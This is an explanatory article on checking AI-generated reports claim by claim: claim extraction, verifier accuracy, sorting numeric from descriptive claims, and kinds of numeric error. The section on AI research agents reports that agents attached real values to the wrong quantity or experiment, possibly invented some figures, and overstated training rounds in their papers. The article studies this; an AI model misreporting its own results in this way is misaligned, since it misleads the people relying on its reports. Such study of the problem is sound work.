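# Numeric and descriptive claims in checking AI-generated text

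## How is a generated report checked claim by claim?

Language models can now search the web and write long reports on a company, a disease or a field of science. Such a report can contain hundreds of factual statements, and some of them are usually wrong. The standard way to find the errors is to check the report claim by claim. A person or a program splits the text into short statements, looks for evidence on each, gives each one a verdict and adds up the verdicts. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues found in *DeepFact* (2026) that a single hard statement in a technical report can take a specialist hours to check, so language models now do much of the checking too.

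The statements fall into two broad kinds. "Harlow Tools earned revenue of $412 million in 2025" is a *numeric claim*, which a checker settles by comparing an explicit value, for a named company and year, with a record. "Harlow Tools complies with the conditions of its bank loan" is a *descriptive claim*, whose truth depends on a status, with no value to compare. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) sorted the claims in AI-written reports on listed companies into these two kinds, using formal definitions based on whether a reader needs a number to judge the claim.

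### From three sentences to a score

Suppose a model writes this about Harlow Tools, an invented company:

> Harlow Tools earned revenue of $412 million in 2025, 8% more than the year before. It employed 2,300 people at the end of the year. The company complies with the conditions of its bank loan.

The checker first extracts *atomic claims*, short statements that it can check without the surrounding text. The opening sentence contains two, one about revenue and one about growth. In the next sentence, the checker has to replace "it" with "Harlow Tools" and "the year" with 2025, or nobody could look the claim up.

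Claim extraction fails more often than one might expect. In *FASTFACT*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) manually checked the 57 claims that an earlier system, SAFE, had extracted from a nineteen-sentence answer, and found 39 problem cases. Some claims were opinions or tautologies, some repeated others, and some statements worth checking were missing. Repetition distorts the score because a fact listed four times is counted four times.

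Next, the checker gathers evidence. It may open the page the report cites, search the web, or read the company's records. In this example, it finds Harlow's annual filing. A *verifier*, either a program or a language model, then compares each claim with the evidence and returns one of three verdicts. *Supported* means the evidence backs every part of the claim. *Contradicted* means the evidence conflicts with at least one part. *Unverifiable* means the evidence is not enough to decide either way.

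| Atomic claim | Kind | What the filing contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $412 million in 2025 | Numeric | 2025 revenue of $412 million | Supported |
| Revenue grew 8% from 2024 to 2025 | Numeric | 2024 revenue of $392 million, so growth of 5.1% | Contradicted |
| Harlow employed 2,300 people at the end of 2025 | Numeric | 2,300 employees on 31 December | Supported |
| Harlow complies with its loan conditions | Descriptive | The size of the loan, nothing on compliance | Unverifiable |

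The last step is to aggregate the results. Two of the four claims are supported, so the *support rate* is 50%. The other two are a bad calculation and a gap in the evidence, which need different repairs, and evaluators can choose how to score the gap. The score also depends on the unit counted. Huang and colleagues check whole sentences to avoid extraction errors, so a sentence with one bad part fails entirely. Under their rule, Harlow's opening sentence is contradicted and the report scores one in three.

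The choice of verifier can change the score even more. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of a Reddit search tool that writes answers from users' comments, ran the same 2,000 claims through two verifiers. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, flagged 28.8% of them as unsupported, while a general language model flagged 11.0%. Only 8.7% of the claims failed both checks.

### How the method developed

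The earliest systems of this type checked biographies against Wikipedia. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extended the approach to other long answers. Its system extracts only statements about a specific event or state, uses the neighbouring sentences to resolve words like "it", and submits each claim as a Google query. The verifier receives up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a short snippet.

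When human annotators compared 320 claims with such search results, they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" class. In that sample, 135 of the 144 "unsupported" claims were inconclusive, so the label reflected insufficient search results far more often than an error in the claim. Wan and colleagues blamed the search snippets, which are only 20 to 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and had their own system fetch whole web pages.

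DeepFact-Eval, a more recent verifier built by Huang and colleagues, reads the entire report for context, plans several searches, summarises the documents it retrieves and then looks in each document for answers to follow-up questions. If it still has too little evidence, it searches again. On 621 claims from research reports, it matched the reference verdict 83.4% of the time, compared with 52.5% for VeriScore running on the same language model. It cost $1.16 a claim. Checking claims in groups of five reduced the cost to $0.30 a claim but lowered accuracy to 77.9%. The comparison with VeriScore may somewhat favour DeepFact-Eval, because experts had revised the reference verdicts after reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments.

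### Truth, support and what anyone can tell

A verdict can address whether a claim is true, whether the cited source supports it, or whether the available evidence is enough to tell. Published scores often don't separate these questions.

Whether a claim is true, whether its citation supports it, and whether outsiders can check it are separate questions. The sentence on Harlow's revenue could be true but cite a news story about a rival firm, which doesn't support it. It could also match the old filing it cites but be false because the company later corrected that filing. Harlow may comply with its loan conditions even though nobody outside the bank can tell.

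Instructions to verifiers differ on whether to check if a claim is true or only if a source supports it. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) checks truth by having the verifier consult reliable public information and label claims Right, Wrong or Unknown. The prompt in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) allows the verifier to consider only the reference text. When a verifier checks only support, as Do Rosario and Atef (2026) explain in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, a claim that is true but does not follow from the document counts as not supported. This rule is sensible for a tool whose answers are meant to come from particular documents, but it is a poor measure of how much a reader would be misled.

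A score's name does not always make clear what it measures. Haque and colleagues report a "factuality rate" of 86.0%, a "hallucination rate" of 11.2% and a "non-verification rate" of 2.9% for OpenAI's research agent. All three are based on the cited pages, so a "hallucination" is a claim that the verifier did not find in its citation, and some of those claims could be true.

The existence of a cited source is even weaker evidence for a claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on biomedical research questions, three models produced 4,649 citations to real papers or trials. A language-model judge found that 37.4% of the citations fully supported the claim beside them, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper.

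Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, measured both support and accuracy in the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. They collected overviews for about 3,500 health questions and graded them against criteria written by physicians. The share of supported statements in an overview had no relation to its grade for accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01), and overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. This is good evidence that support cannot be used to measure quality, but weaker evidence about the truth of single statements, because 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for omissions.

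Careful studies do not count missing evidence as an error. Agnoli and colleagues set aside 10.9% of all statements as indeterminate, mostly because a cited page would not load and the readable ones gave no support. In *CompareDR*, by Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), the verifier tries the cited links first and runs a limited search if those are not enough, and the final judge records whatever remains unresolved. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, built a strict program that traces numbers in AI-written research papers back to the experiments behind them. It did not certify 31 genuine claims in a held-out sample. Human annotators could trace 19 of those 31, so treating "not verified" as "false" would have been wrong for most of them.

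### Measuring the verifier

Verifiers also make mistakes, so researchers test them on claims that people have labelled. For example, a test set might contain 100 claims, 80 with proper support and 20 without. A verifier *accepts* a claim when it returns the verdict "supported".

| | Verifier A | Verifier B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of the 80 with proper support | 76 | 64 | 80 |
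| Accepted, of the 20 without it | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| Precision | 90% | 97% | 80% |
| Recall (true acceptance rate) | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| Agreement with people | 88% | 82% | 80% |

*Precision* is the share of accepted claims that deserve acceptance: 76 of 84 for Verifier A. *Recall* is the share of properly supported claims that the verifier accepts, 76 of 80, and the *true acceptance rate* is the same number under another name. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of claims lacking proper support that the verifier accepts anyway, 8 of 20. (Some authors treat errors as the thing to be found. "Recall" then means the share of errors caught, which for Verifier A is 60%.)

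A verifier's precision depends on the share of the report's claims that are supported. If Verifier A checks a worse report, with 50 supported and 50 unsupported claims, at the same acceptance rates it will accept about 48 of the supported claims and 20 of the unsupported ones. Its precision will drop from 90% to 70%.

The bottom row of the table is misleading, because Verifier A agrees with people more often than Verifier B but lets through four times as many errors. Even the verifier that accepts everything reaches 80% agreement, because most of the claims were fine. GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent, came close to this when Huang and colleagues tried it as a verifier. It accepted 98.9% of supported claims with a precision of 66.7%. Together with its overall accuracy of 69.1%, those figures imply that it also accepted roughly four in five unsupported claims. A stronger model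 can have the same fault to a lesser degree. The language-model verifier that Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested had a recall of 0.95 but accepted 19 of the 53 numbers that annotators could not trace to the right source.

Other verifiers tend to reject too many statements. The one that Agnoli and colleagues used matched human judgments on 81 of 100 statements. It accepted 51 of the 67 statements that people considered supported (76%) and only 3 of the 33 that they considered unsupported (9%). It would make a decent filter for errors, but it underestimated the share of statements that were supported. After correcting for this bias, Agnoli and colleagues raised their estimate of that share among all scorable statements from 47.1% to 56.7%, with a wide range of 45.3% to 68.6%.

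Many benchmarks therefore report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the true acceptance rate and the share of unsupported claims that the verifier catches. A verifier that accepts everything then scores only 50%. Verifiers with similar balanced accuracy can still differ widely in how often they accept unsupported claims. Do Rosario and Atef ran two commercial models on the same 495 claims and got balanced accuracies of 73.3% and 73.8%, a statistical tie, but false acceptance rates of 23.2% and 14.1%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, saw the same effect when they compared their company's engine with one of the models inside it. The engine accepted 2.7 points more of the supported claims and caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones, so the headline scores were indistinguishable.

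A verifier's mistakes can also cancel out in a report's totals. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of encyclopedia articles written by a language model, the verifier had sorted a sample of 99 claims into 33 supported, 33 refuted and 33 with insufficient evidence. People sorted the same claims into 37, 24 and 38. The supported totals differed by only four, although people and the verifier disagreed on about one claim in eight. Such errors may be tolerable when ranking systems by their support rate, but an editor deciding which sentences to fix needs the individual verdicts to be right.

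All of these rates assume that the human labels are correct, which is doubtful for difficult text. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three language-model judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with another, who had labelled a different sample, on 80% to 90%. Huang and colleagues gave doctoral-level specialists claims from reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. Most of the hidden claims contained a planted error. The specialists, working alone, judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and arguments from AI verifiers, they judged 90.9% correctly.

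## What makes a claim numeric or descriptive?

For company reports, Haque and colleagues define a claim as numeric if a checker can confirm or refute it from one or more explicit, measurable values that belong to a specific entity and period. These values can be plain numbers, sums of money, percentages, amounts per share, counts or dates. They define a claim as descriptive if its truth depends "primarily on non-numeric attributes, categorical conditions, or relations" and a checker needs no numeric value to judge it. Their examples include status, compliance, risk, dependencies, policy changes, legal and organisational actions, and records and superlatives.

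A revenue figure is easy to classify under these definitions, but some other common claims are not. Nearly every legal action has a date, so a sentence about one can fall under both definitions. Records are on the descriptive list, but establishing a record requires comparing numbers.

### A record, a date and a rating

Haque and colleagues reproduce the first page of a report on Apple that OpenAI's research agent wrote in June 2025. The page includes the claim that Apple had "a record March-quarter EPS of $1.65". EPS is earnings per share, a company's profit divided by its number of shares.

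Checking the value takes one lookup, because Apple (2025) reported earnings of $1.65 a share in its press release for that quarter. Checking the word "record" takes more work, and how much depends on whether the checker wants to know if a source supports the word or if the word is true. The same press release supports it with the heading "EPS sets March quarter record". To find out whether it is true, the checker needs the figure for every earlier March quarter. The release reports growth of 8% over the previous year, which implies about $1.53 for the March quarter of 2024, but that rules out only one earlier quarter. Older figures also need adjusting for share splits, because a split increases the number of shares and reduces the earnings on each one without changing profit. A program that compared the figures as first published could therefore reject a genuine record.

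The word "record" also goes out of date sooner than the number. Apple's earnings of $1.65 a share in the March quarter of 2025 were a record for that quarter, but a year later Apple (2026) reported a new record of $2.01. The $1.65 figure is still correct for 2025, but it is no longer Apple's March-quarter record.

Another of the AI-written reports said that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace and closed its investigation in February 2024. The page it cited, the CMA's *Investigation into Amazon’s Marketplace*, confirms both actions but dates them to 3 November 2023. The claim combines a legal action, which is descriptive, with a date, which is numeric because it is a value. Haque and colleagues treat the mistake as one about dates. That seems right, since a reader who only wanted to know whether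 the investigation was still open would have got the correct answer.

The agent may have taken the wrong date from further down the CMA's page, which has an entry for 5 February 2024, when the regulator approved the trustee who monitors Amazon's compliance. If so, the error is a misattribution, because the agent attached a real date to the wrong event. A checker that only searched the page for a date in February 2024 would have found one.

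The report on Apple also gives one rating in two forms: "ESG Risk Rating: Low (Score: 18.7)". The rating estimates a company's exposure to environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks. A program can check the score by looking it up, but to check the word it also needs the rating agency's scale. If the agency calls scores between 10 and 20 low, for example, a simple comparison confirms the word. If the agency then revised the score to 17.2, the number in the report would be out of date, but "low" would still be correct.

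### Where to cut the sentence

Splitting a mixed sentence into atomic claims should separate what is true from what is false, but the result depends on how the sentence is split. A simple splitter would turn the Amazon sentence into "The CMA accepted commitments from Amazon in February 2024" and "The CMA closed its Amazon investigation in February 2024". The same wrong date makes both claims false, and an editor can't tell from either verdict that only the date needs fixing.

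Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, divide each claim into a base fact and its qualifiers, such as a time or a place. The verifier reads the base fact and qualifiers together but marks which part is wrong. The score is the number of supported parts divided by the total, and a part that occurs twice counts once. The Amazon sentence shows how much the choice of unit matters:

| Unit of scoring | Supported | Score |
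|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Two claims, each containing the date | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Two base facts and two dates | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Two base facts and one shared date | 2 of 3 | 67% |

Liu and colleagues tested their method on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. With the largest Qwen model they tried, the method's scores differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 points when they scored each claim as a whole. The gain is modest, but the method also shows an editor which words to correct.

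Splitting a claim into parts also helps with sorting, because the parts can be of different kinds. "The CMA closed its investigation" is descriptive, and the date it closed is numeric. But the date can't be checked on its own, because if the investigation were still open, there would be no closing date.

The Apple sentence contains two atomic claims, that Apple earned $1.65 a share in the March quarter of 2025 and that this was its highest figure for any March quarter. If a splitter shortened the second to "Apple's EPS was a record", the claim would cover every quarter of the year, which the press release doesn't say.

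### What splitting loses

Microsoft's *Claimify*, an explainer on a system for extracting claims, shows how losing a condition can reverse a verdict. Its example is a sentence saying that the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when member countries failed to meet their obligations. If a splitter keeps only "The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers", a verifier would probably reject the claim, because there is plenty of evidence that the organisation tries to reduce barriers. Splitting can also create errors that the writer never made. If cars and trucks together are the largest source of greenhouse gases from transport, it doesn't follow that either is the largest source on its own.

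There is also no obvious point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim for each state. But a splitter could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Trivial claims like these are nearly always true, so they would raise a report's support rate without making the report better.

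A claim can also make sense alone and still be too vague to check. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) give the example "unemployment is falling" in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking. A checker needs to know the time interval and which revision of the data to use. Other claims don't specify the population or measure. Replacing "it" with a name, the usual way to make a claim stand alone, doesn't supply these details. Kekatos and colleagues found no criterion in the 121 works they classified for deciding when splitting a claim preserves its truth.

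Extractors therefore have to be judged by their results. Metropolitansky and Larson, who work at Microsoft, tested their own system, Claimify, and three others. Claimify goes through a text sentence by sentence, first removing opinions and other unverifiable content. Next it uses the surrounding text to resolve ambiguity, such as an unclear "they" or "next year". If it can't, it sets the whole sentence aside, which happened to at most 5.4% of sentences, depending on the language model. It then splits what remains into claims.

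The test used 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A language model judged whether each claim followed from the original text, which details the claims covered, and whether they had lost important context.

| | Claimify | VeriScore | SAFE | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that follow from the original text | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.6% | 89.1% |
| Verifiable details that the claims include | 87.6% | 56.1% | 87.4% | 92.2% |
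| Correct decisions to include or omit a detail | 87.9% | 64.7% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| Claims without a harmful loss of context | 80.6% | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.4% |

VeriScore shows why no single row is enough. Its claims were almost always faithful to the text, but they left out nearly half of the verifiable details, so a support rate calculated from them is weak evidence about the rest of the answer. DnD, which splits sentences and restores context in one step, included the most verifiable details but also many opinions.

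The test for lost context is the most relevant here. For each claim, a language model wrote a second version with as much of the original context as possible. Metropolitansky and Larson ran a web search for each version and compared the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, 6.5% of Claimify's claims passed in their short form when the full version failed, and 5.0% failed when the full version passed. In another 7.9%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short one didn't support the full one. Their example is the claim that "Miller has been described as an architect". The original sentence called Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, but a search could find a man named Miller who designs buildings.

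The best system in the comparison, Claimify, still had a problem with about one claim in five, and it led the others by only two or three points. Some of the conflicting verdicts may have arisen because each version of a claim got its own search results. Claimify's extra steps don't seem to explain its lead. Removing the step that filters out opinions lowered its score for covering the right details (an average that gives verifiable and unverifiable details equal weight) from 83.7% to 54.4%, but barely changed its score for context. The same was true when the researchers removed the step that resolves ambiguity.

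Claimify is particularly weak on missing dates. It may accept "The unemployment rate decreased in California" as clear because no phrase in it has two readings, but a checker can do little without knowing the period. Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge the problem but don't want to discard every such sentence, because many texts give no dates. The problem is serious for numeric claims, since a value without a period doesn't meet Haque and colleagues' definition.

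Splitting a short claim may not be worthwhile, even when it is done well. When Liu and colleagues gave verifiers short claims together with the evidence, checking each claim whole worked best. On a measure that combines precision and recall, whole claims scored 86.2% and TriQua's divided claims 85.9% with the larger of two Qwen models, and 87.6% and 83.5% with the smaller one. Divided claims were at a disadvantage because a single rejected part made the entire claim fail. Because the evidence was supplied, the experiment couldn't test whether smaller claims make evidence easier to find, which is one of the main reasons for splitting.

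*The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the label "undercutter" for cases in which a passage supports a claim locally but the context or a missing condition defeats it. This label helps an editor distinguish a claim that is missing a condition from one that was wrong to begin with.

### Sorting by digits or by the check

The simplest way to sort claims is to look for digits. A few lines of code can do this, and everyone who runs them gets the same answer. Some benchmarks use a slightly broader rule. *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes an entry in a fact-checking competition where the numerical task covers claims with quantities or expressions of time.

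Claims can instead be sorted by what the checker must do: look something up, compute a result, compare several values or interpret words. One reason to prefer this, given by Kekatos and colleagues, is that checking a count, sum or comparison requires a program to carry out the operation. A verifier that only measures how closely the claim resembles the evidence isn't enough.

Some claims about Harlow Tools, the invented company, show where the rules part:

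| Claim | By digits | By the check |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow employed 2,300 people at the end of 2025 | Numeric | Look up a value |
| Harlow's revenue more than doubled in a decade | Descriptive | Look up two values and compute |
| Harlow is the largest toolmaker in its state | Descriptive | Choose a measure, then compare companies |
| Harlow holds ISO 9001 certification | Numeric | Look up a status |
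| Harlow has a cautious management | Descriptive | Interpret |

The revenue claim contains no digits, but checking it takes only arithmetic. ISO 9001 is a quality management standard, and the number is only part of its name. A rule that treats claims as numeric when they contain digits would send both claims to the wrong kind of verifier.

Sorting claims by how they are checked is also difficult, because the check can depend on the available evidence. For example, the claim that Harlow complies with its loan conditions looks purely descriptive, even if the bank requires the company's debt to stay below three times its yearly earnings. A checker with the loan agreement and the accounts could test that condition by dividing debt by earnings. Without those documents, the checker would have to look for a statement from the company or its auditor and decide what it covers.

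Sorting claims by the check they need is still the better rule for choosing a verifier, because a claim that needs a calculation should go to something that can calculate. But this sorting requires judgement, which produces errors. In *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of numerical claims, a trained classifier sorted claims into four types: temporal, statistical, interval and comparison. Two people reviewed 250 of them and found 199 in the right category, an error rate of about one in five. This figure is only a rough guide to how often a sorter would confuse numeric with descriptive claims, because the classifier was sorting only numeric claims and the researchers used the review to improve it.

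### What misplaced claims do to the score

Putting claims in the wrong group doesn't change a report's overall support rate, but it can badly distort the separate rates for numeric and descriptive claims. The descriptive rate is distorted most when there are few descriptive claims. Suppose a set of reports contains 800 numeric claims, of which 70% are supported, and 200 descriptive claims, of which 90% are supported, and a sorter puts a random 20% of each kind in the wrong group.

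| | Correct sorting | 20% in the wrong group |
|---|---|---|
| Support rate, "numeric" group | 560 of 800 (70%) | 484 of 680 (71%) |
| Support rate, "descriptive" group | 180 of 200 (90%) | 256 of 320 (80%) |
| Support rate, all claims | 740 of 1,000 (74%) | 740 of 1,000 (74%) |

The gap between numeric and descriptive claims has shrunk from 20 points to 9. The "descriptive" group's rate has fallen so far because half of its claims are now numeric.

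Random sorting errors make the two kinds of claim look more alike, but a consistent error can create a difference where none exists. Suppose 80% of the claims of each kind are supported. The numeric claims include 50 ratings, only 20 of which are supported, and the sorter moves all 50 to the descriptive group. The numeric rate rises to 83% and the descriptive rate falls to 72%, although no verdict has changed.

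Haque and colleagues publish separate rates for numeric and descriptive claims but report no test of how accurately they sorted them. Their averages also don't quite add up. In one set of reports, OpenAI's agent made an average of 25.4 numeric and 3.1 descriptive claims per report. These sum to 28.5, but the stated total is 27.8, and the difference is too large to be a rounding error. Some claims may have been counted as both kinds, or the descriptive average may leave out reports that had no descriptive claims.

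Their treatment of ratings could matter more. They count mistakes about ESG ratings as numeric errors, even for ratings from the agency MSCI, which uses letters. ESG ratings accounted for 31% of the numeric errors by OpenAI's agent. Classifying ratings as descriptive would probably have raised that agent's support rate for numeric claims and lowered it for descriptive claims.

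## How do numeric claims go wrong?

A writer can get any part of a numeric claim wrong. Sometimes the value itself is bad because the writer miscopied it, miscalculated it or made it up. In other cases the value is genuine but the words around it are wrong. Harlow Tools, the invented company, can supply an example of each common error:

| Error | In the generated report | In the records |
|---|---|---|
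| Miscopied | Revenue of $421 million in 2025 | $412 million |
| Miscalculated | Revenue of $206,000 per employee in 2025 | $412 million and 2,300 employees, so about $179,000 |
| Wrong unit or scale | Revenue of $412,000 in 2025 | "412,000" in a table in thousands of dollars |
| Wrong period | Revenue of $392 million in 2025 | $392 million for 2024 |
| Wrong entity or metric | Profit of $412 million in 2025 | $412 million of revenue |
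| Outdated | A current workforce of 2,300 | 2,300 at the end of 2025, but 2,100 since a factory sale |
| Falsely precise | A market share of 24.83% | "About a quarter" |
| Invented | Research spending of $31 million in 2025 | No figure for research spending |

The sentence alone rarely shows which error occurred. If no other record contains $421 million, the model probably swapped two digits. If a rival company earned $421 million, the model may have taken the figure from the wrong row, which would make the error a misattribution. A verifier would mark the claim as contradicted in both cases, but someone trying to prevent a repeat needs to know the cause.

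### Copying, arithmetic and scale

Copying a number is harder for software when the source is a scan. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents on 70 questions about scanned volumes of US Treasury accounts, each with one exact figure as its answer. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, answered correctly in 64.8% of its attempts. Most failed attempts ended in a wrong number rather than no number, and the most common cause was a misread digit.

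One question asked for the combined balance of the states' and territories' unemployment accounts in June 1945. The answer is $6,679,298,407.45, but the last 8 is faint, and 16 of the 30 attempts gave $6,679,296,407.45. A reader can confirm the 8 from the same page, either by subtracting withdrawals from receipts or by adding up the 51 separate accounts. Another possible error is to give the table's grand total, $7,315,691,196.62, which includes a railroad account that the question excludes.

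A model can get arithmetic wrong even when it has the right inputs. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* describes a language model that wrote 25 hospital discharge summaries from patient data. The model got the patient's age wrong in a third of them, although it had the dates of birth and discharge. The proposed remedy was to calculate the age with ordinary code and give the model the result.

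Errors of scale may be more typical of people. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 79 concerned numbers:

- 29 were wrong values with the right number of digits, such as capital of 30 million yen for 35 million.
- 24 were wrong dates.
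- 15 had the wrong number of digits, such as two tons for 20,000 tons.
- 11 had the wrong unit or period, such as "per barrel" for "per gallon".

Iwamoto and colleagues then applied the same categories to 620 false answers from two collections of language-model errors. Only one answer had the wrong number of digits, the wrong unit or a mistyped Japanese character. Most of the models' wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones.

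That comparison is only suggestive. Most of the 620 answers came from a collection whose makers deliberately induced a model to give false answers, so they may not resemble its accidental errors. The models were also answering questions rather than reading a table headed "in thousands of dollars", where scale errors are easier to make.

Counts of numeric errors also depend on the categories used. In the newspaper's corrections, Iwamoto and colleagues classified "sales" printed in place of "operating profit" as a wrong word. If the word described a figure, as seems likely in a business newspaper, a fact-checker would call the same mistake a real number attached to the wrong metric.

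### Real numbers in the wrong place

The most direct evidence on misattribution comes from AI research agents, which run experiments and write papers about them. In a public benchmark, nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems, and only 21 of the 135 submissions passed its integrity review. Alfaqeeh and colleagues were able to investigate whether the agents had invented their numbers because the benchmark's creators had released the agents' working files along with the papers.

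Annotators examined 256 numbers from 18 papers and gave each one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file contains this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The files contain the value, but it measures something else or comes from another experiment | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the available files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, such as a threshold, or was extracted by mistake | 45 |

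Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appeared in the agent's files but referred to something else. The sample overrepresented numbers that the researchers' automatic checker had already certified. After they reweighted it to represent all eligible numbers in these papers, the share was 81%.

Several kinds of mix-up recurred. One paper reported 0.045 as its method's error, but the value was a standard deviation (a measure of spread) from a different run. Another paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the score came from the baseline, the simpler method used for comparison. A third reported an average over three runs, but the annotators could match the number only to a single run or to a different measure of error. Mistakes like these can do more damage than a wrong digit, because the paper's main comparison is meaningless if the baseline's score appears under the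 new method's name.

The labels are fairly reliable, but they come from members of the research team. One annotator labelled the whole sample, and a second independently labelled 48 of the numbers. They agreed on 45, up from 41 before the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules. In a separate test, the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels. Five labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so the count of 47 is more likely to be too low than too high.

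Some of the six "not found" values seem to be quotations from earlier research, and others look like results that the agent calculated while writing and never saved. A few had no plausible source, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that the files alone can't prove that the agent fabricated any of them.

A number that matches a value in the files may still be invented, because these agents produce so many values that almost any short number will match one. When the researchers altered numbers by adding 7 to the last decimal place, 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. An invented number could therefore match an unrelated entry and be labeled "wrong source". That may have happened with a reported multiplier of 1.57, which the annotators found only in a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The mix-ups with a standard deviation and a baseline are more convincing,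 because the files contain the same value for a closely related quantity. Misattribution is still the best explanation for most of the 47, but the share of invented numbers is uncertain.

The study also left out whole numbers, so it provides no rate for counts or years, though agents do get those wrong. The benchmark's judge, a language model, found one paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

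#### The same pattern in medicine and finance

Researchers who combine the results of medical trials have to extract figures from each published paper. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models from 2024 on this task, using 36 studies related to the treatment of sepsis. Reviewers distinguished incorrect values, such as a figure for the wrong treatment group or time point, from fabricated ones. In the first of three rounds, they counted 50 incorrect and 22 fabricated values among the trial outcomes, across all models and prompts. For one model, Claude 3 Sonnet, fabricated values outnumbered incorrect ones by seven to five.

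Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, tested three somewhat newer models on 58 trials and counted 2,296 incorrect values but only 163 wrong units. One model gave the size of a control group as 32 when it was 17. In another error, a model gave the percentage of men in the treatment group as 10%, which was the figure for the whole trial, when it was 5%. In both studies, the models most often failed by leaving a value out, which would make a report less complete but wouldn't add a false claim. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The mix of errors is more informative, although it may have changed too.

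Trial reports make misattribution easy because they print figures for two or more groups side by side. Company filings also make it easy because they repeat much the same tables and phrases every year. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, asked language models questions about the filings of 43 companies. One model gave the correct two percentages but swapped their years, so a fall from 70% in 2022 to 65% in 2023 became a rise. Another answer attributed one company's improvement in cash to a second company, whose cash position had worsened. Jiang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the search step, where similar paragraphs from other years often pushed the passage from the right year down the list of results.

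### Wrong query or wrong sentence?

A number from a database can go wrong at two main steps. The agent first writes a query, an instruction that selects and counts records, and then puts the result into a sentence. A bad query gives a wrong number, even if the agent copies it perfectly. The agent can also misstate a correct result when writing the sentence.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DataSTORM*, checked the two steps separately. DataSTORM is an AI agent that writes research reports using databases and the web, and its developers tested it on a large database of armed conflicts and protests. One of them checked 50 numbers from 18 reports against the queries and result tables behind them:

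| | Correct | Unsure | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the query answer the question? | 47 | 3 | 0 |
| Does the sentence report the result faithfully? | 43 | 2 | 5 |

All five confirmed errors arose when a result table was turned into a sentence. They also passed an internal check, in which a language model compares each drafted section with its cited evidence and flags unsupported claims. The agent's queries may sometimes be wrong too, because a sample of 50 with no failures is compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%, and the reviewer was unsure about three queries.

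The two scores measure errors that need different repairs. If most errors occur in the writing, developers can have a program insert the numbers, but that would not fix a query that counted the wrong events.

Two sound queries can also produce a false comparison. Liu, Jiang and colleagues describe a case in which two queries for the same report defined "political violence" differently, one by a broad category and the other by a list of event types. In another case, one query counted events in which Fano, an armed group in Ethiopia, was a main participant, while the other also searched for the name among associated groups and in notes. If the report compares such counts to show a trend, some of the apparent change may come from the definitions. Checking each number separately would not reveal this, because each can be correct under its own definition.

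DataSTORM has a component that looks for such mismatches and requests new queries. On ten topics, it raised a consistency score from 0.41 to 0.55, where 1 means that all related queries used equivalent definitions. A language model assigned the scores, so they are approximate, but they suggest that mismatches remained common after the correction.

### Why a wrong number reads smoothly

*CHI* (2026), which proposes a way to score errors in summaries, gives the example of a summary that correctly names Goldman Sachs as the buyer in a takeover but states the price as $4.2 billion instead of $2.8 billion. A wrong digit seldom clashes with the rest of a text the way a wrong word often does. Readers can notice it only if they know roughly what the figure should be, or if the text contains another number that conflicts with it.

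Language models are also good at producing wrong numbers that look normal. A model writes by choosing likely continuations, so when it lacks the right value or fails to use it, it tends to produce something that resembles the numbers in its training text. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found evidence of this in single digits. In many real-world data sets, small first digits are more common than large ones. Under Benford's law, a number begins with the digit *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9.

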